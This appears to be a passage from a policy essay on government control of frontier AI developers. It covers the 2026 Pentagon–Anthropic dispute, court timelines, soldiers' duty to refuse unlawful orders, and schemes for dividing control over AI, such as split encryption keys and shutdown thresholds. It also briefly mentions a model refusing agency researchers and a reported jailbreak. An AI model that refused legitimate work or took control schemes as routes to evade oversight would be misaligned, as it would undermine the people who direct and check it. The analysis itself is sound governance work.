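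The third possibility is that the company is in armed revolt. If federal marshals arrived with a court order to inspect the data centre and the company's drones fired on them, the Insurrection Act would apply, so the president would be acting with Congress's permission. He could also cite the *Prize Cases* of 1863, in which the Supreme Court upheld Abraham Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports and said that a president may meet a rebellion with force without waiting for Congress. The troops could probably destroy the data centre if necessary. But the authority to put down a revolt should end with the revolt, so it would be hard to use it to justify operating the company's AI after the drones had stopped firing.

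A company could also threaten the state by disabling the army's planning software or attacking the power grid. Brooks argues that new technology has made it hard to say what counts as force, and that laws and theories about soldiers may overlook threats from AI, cyberattacks or financial manipulation. A cyberattack on the grid would plausibly be an "unlawful obstruction" under the Insurrection Act. A president planning an executive coup might wrongly describe a company's refusal to renew a contract the same way. The October 2026 ruling suggests that judges would look at the facts before accepting a claim of rebellion, but it concerned section 12406, and they might defer more under the older Insurrection Act.

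### How quickly a court could act

The company could sue to recover its data centre. A landlord could also sue, as could another customer whose work the troops had seized. If the president had taken command of a state's National Guard, the state could sue, as Illinois and California did. Employees in military custody could ask a judge to order their release. Individual members of Congress usually cannot sue, because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that a general loss of legislative power does not count as a personal injury.

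| President's order | First ruling against it | Later ruling | Who had control in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 8 April 1952 | 21 days | Supreme Court, after 55 days | The government, for almost all of it |
| Los Angeles, 7 June 2025 | 5 days | Appeals court, after 503 days | The president, until the troops left in December 2025 |
| Chicago, 4 October 2025 | 5 days | Supreme Court, after 80 days | The president commanded the troops but could not deploy them |

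A judge could move faster than this in an emergency, and a company that expected a raid would have its court filings ready. But the first order may matter less to the company than whether the appeal judges let soldiers stay in its building during the appeal. The Supreme Court took more than two months over the Chicago case although the government had asked for "immediate" relief, as the legal newsletter Law Dork noted. That delay hurt the president because a judge's order kept his troops off the streets, while a similar delay in Los Angeles helped him because the troops stayed.

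If soldiers have already seized the company, a court can order them out and award compensation. In 1952 the steel companies argued successfully that compensation afterwards would not be enough, partly because earlier cases had left it doubtful whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. The argument would be stronger for an AI company, because a government could return a model's weights and still keep a copy, which Truman could not do with a steel mill. A judge could order officials to delete every copy and threaten them with contempt of court, but would have no good way to confirm that they had obeyed.

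The courts also have no soldiers, and the marshals who enforce their orders belong to the Justice Department. Truman obeyed the Supreme Court within hours. A president bent on an executive coup might not, but a clear public ruling could still help officers to refuse him, much as de Gaulle's broadcast helped the conscripts in Algeria. A two-to-one decision under appeal would help them much less.

### When soldiers must refuse

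American soldiers are required to obey only lawful orders. Under the rules for courts-martial, they are to presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. A soldier who follows an illegal order has a defence unless he knew it was illegal or a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William Calley could not use this defence for killing Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, because anyone of ordinary sense would know that soldiers may not shoot unarmed prisoners.

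An order to occupy a data centre is much harder to recognise as illegal than an order to massacre civilians. A captain might be told to secure a building at a certain address and protect federal property inside. Whether the order is lawful could depend on a proclamation he has not read, a classified report about the company and the meaning of "wire communication". He might think it 60 per cent likely that the order is illegal and still face less legal risk by obeying. He can get up to five years in prison if he refuses and a court later finds the order lawful, but if he obeys and it turns out to be unlawful, he will probably have a good defence, because its illegality was not obvious. The rules on obeying orders therefore deter massacres much better than they deter an orderly, bloodless occupation.

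Officers who obeyed unlawful orders once faced a greater personal risk than they do now. During an undeclared naval conflict with France, Congress authorised the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's administration also ordered the seizure of ships coming from them. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* on its way from a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that he had to pay damages because the president's instructions could not make the seizure legal. Congress later reimbursed him. Today's officers have more protection from personal lawsuits, and the president can pardon them for federal crimes. Presidents who issue such orders have also had less to fear since 2024, when the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

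American politicians have begun to argue openly about refusing military orders. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious, and the Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing him. The members stated the law correctly but did not say which orders they meant, so the video offered officers little help with doubtful cases. Officers could still have learned from Defence Secretary Hegseth's reaction that it was risky to talk about refusing.

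### The removal of commanders and military lawyers

An officer who doubts that an order is lawful would normally ask a judge advocate, a military lawyer. These lawyers are valuable because they can read the proclamation and the statute while the troops prepare to deploy. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with judge advocates' independent advice, but it does not stop the president from replacing the most senior of them.

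According to Brooks, in the first two months of his second term Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the Navy and Coast Guard, the vice chief of the Air Force and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He later removed others, including the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hegseth said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders, and argued that he could not change the culture of the armed forces while keeping the officers who had helped create it. Supporters could add that civilian control gives an elected president the right to choose his senior commanders, and that President Barack Obama also dismissed a general.

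Five former defence secretaries, who had served presidents of both parties, called the dismissals reckless in February 2025 and asked Congress to hold hearings. Brooks describes the dismissals as a sharp break with the past that teaches officers that displeasing the president will end their careers. She also observes that civilians are now very firmly in control of the military, which suggests that civilian control alone does not protect the constitution. A president has good reason to dismiss a commander who is incompetent or obstructs lawful policy. The dismissal of the lawyers is more worrying for an order like the one to occupy a data centre, because their successors know why they were dismissed. There is no public evidence that any successor has approved an order he believed to be illegal, though a cautious lawyer who did so would be unlikely to leave any.

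### China

By law, China's armed forces are under the Communist Party's leadership. Xi Jinping commands them as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which is formally both a party body and a state body, with the same members. A Chinese officer who put the law above the party's leaders would be challenging the basis of his own command, whereas an American officer can ask whether the president has exceeded the powers that Congress gave him.

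In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, one of the Chinese army's best units, refused a spoken order to lead it into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The leadership replaced him, and his unit took part in the crackdown in June. A military court sentenced him to five years in prison. In January 2026, China's defence ministry announced an investigation of General Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer below Xi. The army's newspaper accused him of corruption and of undermining Xi's authority as chairman. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either charge is true, but other generals will have noticed that the newspaper treated disloyalty to the chairman as an offence in its own right.

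Chinese companies also have statutory duties to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support and cooperate with intelligence work, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical assistance to the police and state security agencies. Under a 2010 law on mobilisation for national defence, companies must let the state requisition their property, with compensation. Some democracies have similar powers, and companies in China sometimes comply slowly. But a Chinese developer could not expect an independent court to block such a demand.

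The Chinese Communist Party rarely needs soldiers to discipline a company. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. The offering would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators, and he largely disappeared from public view for months. The party could use similar pressure on an AI developer long before it became too powerful to restrain. But if the party's leader wanted the developer's AI for himself, neither the company nor the army would have a lawful way to refuse.

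## How the Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of federal business. The dispute is probably the best test yet of how far a government can coerce a frontier AI developer without using force.

### From the contract to the ultimatum

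American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the arrangement worked well for more than a year. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security agencies used a special version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person involved.

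Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in a public statement, which Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life before the law caught up. He thought frontier models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, though he did not oppose such weapons in principle. He added that they could not be relied on to match the judgement of professional troops.

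Surveillance of opponents and weapons that don't depend on soldiers who could refuse orders would both be useful in an executive coup. But Anthropic's limits offered little practical protection against one, because they were only contract terms, which a president willing to break the law could have broken. The company had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

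In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, continued to exchange draft wording by email, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

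Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he said, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without its limits on use. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. He publicly refused Hegseth's demand on 26 February.

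### Two posts and two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out, and he threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

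Hegseth's order could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of a contract. Stratechery pointed out that Anthropic depends on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud computing, and that all three have Pentagon contracts. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute without the military using force. That evening OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

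The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws. 10 U.S.C. 3252 dates from 2010 and applies to sensitive military systems. Executive agencies in general can use 41 U.S.C. 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Michael had kept negotiating in the meantime. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notices, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

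Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging the first designation and the two social media orders before a federal trial judge in San Francisco. Challenges to the second designation go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so the company had to fight over the same events in two courts.

### Why a California judge rejected the first designation

District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish Anthropic as it had.

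Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a military system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had instead stated its conditions openly and refused to sign without them.

The government's evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government's lawyers later retreated from this claim. Anthropic showed that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It could make changes only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors would test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its only remaining argument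 was that it could no longer trust the company.

Lin also found procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth had only asserted that none were available. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government's lawyers admitted that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors, though he had never withdrawn it.

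She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. Her evidence of retaliation included the post in which Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the memo in which Michael complained about its statements to the press.

### Why the appeals court upheld the second

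The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. The war with Iran had begun the day after Trump's post.

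Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted. On 25 September, Rao and Katsas upheld the designation over the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
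|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product or its information |
| Ruling | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |
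| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts while the company seeks a rehearing |

The difference in wording let the majority rule for the Pentagon without saying that Lin had misread her statute. Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" must refer to something hostile, like the sabotage earlier in the list. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's motives did not matter. The words "extract data" give this reading some support because they don't imply malice. But almost every supplier arranges or controls its own product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would be a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut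 off an agency that had not paid its bills.

The majority accepted that Anthropic could not access an installed model, but reasoned that the company still influences what Claude will do by training it and supplying new versions. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

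According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), two incidents supported this concern. Claude had refused requests from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible Pentagon operation would violate its terms. The first incident seems minor from the account in Lin's order. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

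The majority's general point about training is sound. Lamerton and Roger's auditing experiments suggest that the Pentagon's tests could miss something a supplier had trained into a model. But this applies equally to OpenAI and every other developer. The Pentagon could answer that a company with strong views about how its model is used has more reason to train those views into it. However, a company that planned to do so secretly would have been wiser to sign the contract without voicing those views.

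The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, and differences between the statutes cannot explain that disagreement. The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, but concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this view, because he offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted the term. Lin relied on a later court filing in which the government said it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed. If that was the government's concern, accepting the term would not have removed the supposed risk. The majority's explanation fits the exclusion from Pentagon contracts fairly well, but it is harder to apply to a ban on unrelated commercial business.

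Henderson thought that section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252, and would therefore have held that the Pentagon had used section 4713 unlawfully. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

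### Ben Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued within days of the ultimatum that the legal merits were somewhat beside the point. He presented this as a description of how states behave and said he did not want the government to destroy Anthropic.

He starts from the premise that law depends on somebody's ability to enforce it. He calls international law "fake" because no body above the states can make them obey. In his view, when the United States attacked Iran, its military strength decided who was in the right.

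Thompson's next premise is that some weapons limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but attacking North Korea is much more dangerous because it has nuclear weapons. He takes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons from Amodei, who had said in January that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". If AI is that powerful, Thompson argues, a company that builds it and decides how others may use it is creating a power base that could rival the American military.

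Thompson concludes that the United States will not tolerate this. He argues that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei unless the company accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president. He grants that current models do not rival the military, but his argument is about where Amodei says the technology is going.

Thompson's argument is easiest to dispute where it moves from international to domestic law. Governments have no higher authority over them, but Anthropic and the Pentagon both answer to American courts. The government appealed Lin's first order without asking for an emergency suspension, and Anthropic remained excluded under the designation it had failed to block. Thompson could reply that courts depend on the executive choosing to obey them, which is true, but the executive largely did so here, so force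 alone does not explain what happened.

Thompson's argument also relies heavily on Amodei's remark, even though the remark was an analogy about chip exports. And North Korea is an awkward example for Thompson's conclusion, because its nuclear weapons are the reason other states leave it alone. If a company had the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal, the government might be unable to destroy the company. The argument gives a government a reason to act while the company is still weak, but it doesn't show that the government would win if it waited.

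Robert Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, objected in March that Thompson treats what powerful states predictably do as something everyone else should accept. The criticism is partly fair. Thompson calls his case "basic and brutal" rather than moral, but he also writes that he would prefer the government to hold this power instead of Amodei, and that Anthropic "needs to align itself" with reality.

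Wiblin also doubted that the theory explained this dispute. A government that saw AI as a privately owned nuclear weapon would presumably have worried about the whole industry, proposed legislation and tried to keep AI researchers on its side. The US government instead punished one company and signed contracts with its rivals. Michael's email of 4 March also supports Wiblin's doubt, since few governments would be close to a deal with a company they regarded as a rival military power.

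### Should a vendor limit what an army does?

The Pentagon defended its position on democratic grounds. Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," should decide what the armed forces do. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, made the argument more carefully. In his view, even a simple limit requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous, or whether a weapon protecting a ship near a hostile coast is defensive. If the supplier interprets its own terms, it is making military policy that voters cannot change.

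In a court declaration, Michael gave the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Still, an officer could reasonably object to having to call a company during an attack. Thayer (2026), who works at the America First Policy Institute and had filed a brief for the government in the other case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

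Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that it could buy from someone else. Wiblin agrees that the Pentagon had a reasonable argument for ending the contract. He objects to what followed because he thinks a democracy should let people decline to work on projects they think wrong without ruining them for refusing. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of AI as to say the military should use it however it likes. Luckey could answer that the public can impose such limits through Congress, and that a law would bind every supplier.

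Laws passed by Congress would be better than private terms that a company can change. But "all lawful uses" lets the executive judge first whether a use is legal, and Hegseth had already dismissed senior military lawyers he considered obstructive. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome a contractual limit in case of a less scrupulous successor.

Luckey's argument seems strongest against a company that decides case by case during operations, or one that an army can't replace. It is weaker against a supplier that states its terms in advance and that others are ready to replace. The Pentagon had several alternatives in February 2026, so Anthropic could withhold its product but not veto a military operation.

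### What the pressure cost and what it achieved

The Pentagon's most obvious lawful sanction was to stop buying from Anthropic, but this was a modest threat because the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, so most of the government's leverage came from frightening other customers and suppliers.

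The Pentagon's pressure quickly frightened Anthropic's customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company with doubts, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis, yet it stood for 27 days before Judge Lin blocked it. A company with less money might not have survived even a short period of such pressure.

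The narrower exclusion has lasted much longer, but its effect is uneven. According to Mondaq, it covers products used to carry out a Pentagon contract and does not require a contractor to remove Claude from the rest of its business. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

Anthropic did not give up its two limits, and the government soon wanted more of its technology. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Amodei on Claude Mythos, the model unusually good at hacking. News reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to use it. The government also risked alienating the people it would need if it ever tried to run a frontier model itself. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting personally, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers'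 competitor.

A second confrontation, in June 2026, was shorter and more effective. On a Friday evening, the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Krikorian's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national, including some of its own staff, and said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for all customers. The newsletter *AI #173* reports that the administration was reacting to Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Officials complained that Amodei had not taken the problem seriously enough.

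The government thus stopped public use of two leading models within hours and without troops. But the order worked because Anthropic obeyed it. The company still had the weights and the chips, and its American staff could presumably have kept using the models internally. Export controls would not have stopped a developer planning to use its AI for a coup.

Neither confrontation is strong evidence about a controlling developer, whose AI the state could not replace. Hegseth could threaten to exclude Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to sign. If no rival came close, carrying out the same threat would deprive the army of its best AI while the developer kept it. Anthropic also offered to help the Pentagon switch away from its AI, which a company seeking power over the state would have no reason to do. The dispute shows that a government can hurt a law-abiding company that has competitors, though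 even with those competitors available, the US government needed six months to phase out a product it had called an unacceptable risk.

### The White House accord and nationalisation

By autumn the government was seeking influence over the whole industry, which is closer to what Wiblin had said a worried government would do. On 29 September, four days after the ruling in Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

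The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. In early October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The appointment gives the president an official whose job is to deal with all the leading developers, though it cannot by itself give him legal power to take over a company. After the events of February and June, the developers' executives have reason to treat Clayton's requests as more than suggestions.

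Some people expect the government to go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028, because it would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. His reasoning resembles Thompson's, and the removal of Amodei that Thompson imagined would come close to a state takeover. Supporters of government control can argue that the state can better protect the weights from foreign spies, and that voters can at least remove a president.

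The dispute with Anthropic led the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen to complain that everyone who had wanted government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin, who quotes him, replies that people can support public safety rules for AI without supporting every way the government uses its power. Residents can support a fire chief's power to close streets in an emergency and still object if he demands bribes to reopen them.

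Nationalisation would answer Luckey's objection to corporate executives deciding how the armed forces can use AI, since public officials would decide instead. However, the president would probably appoint those officials and could dismiss them. Anthropic's refusal became public and reached two courts because the company did not work for the president. A state laboratory director who refused the same demand could resign, as Nixon's attorney general did, but the president would then look for a replacement who would accept it.

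## How control over decisive AI could be divided

If the armed forces can seize an AI developer and operate its AI, whoever commands them may gain exclusive access to it, but if they cannot, a developer that defies the government may escape control altogether. Protecting the developer from soldiers makes it harder for a president to capture the AI but easier for the company to defy the president, and giving soldiers the means to operate the AI has the opposite effect.

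Control could in principle be divided in two ways. Troops might be able to disable the AI but not operate it, or several authorities might have to agree before anyone could use a captured model. A good safeguard therefore makes the AI easy to stop and hard for any one person to use. It also matters who can remove the safeguard, because the people it restrains will have reason to try.

### Civilian custody of the atomic bomb

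The United States faced a similar problem after 1945, when it had to decide who should hold its nuclear weapons. The Army had built them, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new agency run by five civilian commissioners. The Commission took over on 1 January 1947, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *AEC and control of nuclear weapons*. The president kept the power to order the Commission to hand weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it.

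At first there were few bombs to fight over. The United States had about 13 in April 1947, when David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, reported the number to President Truman, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978). None of them had been assembled, and there were no trained teams to do it.

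The military asked for the whole stockpile at a meeting on 21 July 1948, about four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. According to Wellerstein (2025), a historian of nuclear weapons, Defence Secretary James Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that troops needed to handle a weapon regularly before they could rely on it. Lilienthal answered that only the Commission had the expertise to look after the bombs safely, and said the larger question was whether civilians or soldiers should control them. Truman told the group that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused Forrestal's request.

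Civilian custody was weaker in practice than on paper. At one storage site, 11 Commission employees worked beside about 500 military personnel, roughly 200 of whom provided security. The military also inspected and maintained the bombs under the Commission's supervision, because the Commission was short of staff. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the soldiers from taking the bombs. But an officer who took one without the president's order would have broken a clear rule in front of hundreds of people, and that probably protected the bombs better than the civilians could. A civilian agency that kept its AI in data centres on military bases would also depend on soldiers' respect for the law.

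### How the military gained custody

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) attributes the Commission's loss of custody of the bombs to a long series of small decisions. In 1950 Truman let the armed forces keep the non-nuclear parts of some bombs in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The Commission kept the nuclear cores in the United States, so nobody overseas could complete a bomb until a core arrived by air. This was a stronger safeguard than having 11 civilians at a storage site, because it did not depend on the soldiers' obedience.

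The Commission's custody of nuclear weapons did not last long. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman gave the military a small number of complete weapons without first consulting the Commission. President Eisenhower gave the military more cores in 1953, and in 1956 he approved the automatic transfer of the entire stockpile in an emergency. The Commission's share had fallen below 10 per cent by fiscal year 1961, according to a chronology that the White House aide Sam Belk forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. The military received the last finished weapons in 1967. By then warheads were on missiles in silos and submarines, and commanders might have had only minutes to act.

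Later designs contributed to the change by sealing the nuclear core inside the weapon. Wellerstein points out that engineers could have designed the weapons differently if civilian custody had been the main concern. Armies that adopt AI will face similar choices. A commander who needs an answer from a model within seconds will not want to wait for a civilian to unlock the model, and each exception to civilian control will probably have a sensible military reason.

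### Locks and two-person rules

Once the military held the nuclear weapons, locks provided some of the control that civilian custody had provided. In late 1960, members of Congress visited NATO bases and found American nuclear weapons loaded on allied aircraft ready to take off. They recommended locks, and President Kennedy ordered them in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the programme for Congress, supported the locks but worried about fitting them to every weapon before the forces had experience using the locks.

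Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four possible aims for a lock, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- stopping a single mentally ill person from using the weapon
- meeting the legal and political requirement for American control
- preventing American or allied troops from using it without authority in a crisis or battle
- making it useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it

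Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a disturbed individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. He did not think they could fully protect a seized weapon. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock. Seizure by an organised group is the case that most resembles the capture of an AI developer.

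Whoever holds the code to a locked nuclear weapon controls whether it can be used. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer stationed with the weapon. If that officer had it, the weapon would be as ready for use as it was without a lock, and no better protected from him. Similarly, encrypting an AI model doesn't protect it from a defence minister who holds the only key.

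Under the two-person rule, at least two people must be present at many stages of work on nuclear weapons. In American missile silos, the crew must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The rule stops someone acting alone, but not two people who agree to act together. It also doesn't apply to the president, who needs nobody's consent to order a nuclear attack.

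The Quebec Agreement of 1943 required the United States to get Britain's consent before using the bomb against another country, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Britain gave up this veto in January 1948. The veto limited the American government itself, whereas custody, locks and the two-person rule made it harder for officers to use nuclear weapons without the president.

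### Why a model is harder to hold than a bomb

Someone who hands over a model's weights can keep a copy, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission no longer had a bomb once it gave that bomb to the Air Force. Thieves also have many more opportunities to steal a model, because its value comes from many people using it every day, while a bomb spends almost its entire life in storage.

AI models are also harder to inspect than missiles. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz describe. No comparable instrument can show whether a model will obey the law or one particular person.

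The closest equivalent to storing bomb cores separately would be to encrypt the model's weights and divide the key. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key into five shares so that any three can rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. The developer, the defence ministry, the legislature, the highest court and an allied government could each hold a share. If each holder independently had a 10 per cent chance of joining in a misuse of the model, the chance that at least three would join would be about 0.9 per cent. If each also had an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to approve a legitimate use, the chance of that use being blocked would be the same.

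| Who must agree | Chance that misuse goes ahead | Chance that legitimate use fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two holders | 1% | 19% |
| Any three of five holders | 0.9% | 0.9% |

On these numbers, a three-of-five rule is far better than a single holder in both respects. But the holders may not be independent. A president who controls the defence ministry and has packed the highest court needs only one more share. The computers also have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a dishonest operator might copy them then, so dividing the key protects much less against operators than against troops who seize a stored model.

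Stopping the AI could require fewer shares than running it. If any two of the five holders could shut down a data centre but four had to approve restarting it, soldiers who captured the building would gain very little. However, this would also make mistaken shutdowns more likely. If each holder has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly wanting a shutdown, the chance that at least two do is about 8 per cent. That might be tolerable for a research centre but not for air defences during a war.

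### What rival armed forces can prevent

Governments have long tried to prevent coups by counterbalancing, which means keeping several armed bodies under separate commands so that none can seize power alone. In 1999, James Quinlivan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described the practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there maintained a second army beside the regular one and staffed it with people tied to them by family, tribe or sect. The second army only had to be close enough to the capital, and strong enough, to fight the units that might attempt a coup; it did not need to be able to win a civil war.

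De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested the idea with data on many countries' security forces over time and 16 case studies. She found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate several forces. A member of a presidential guard may lose his privileges, or his life, if the plotters win, so he has less reason than an ordinary officer to join the side that seems to be winning.

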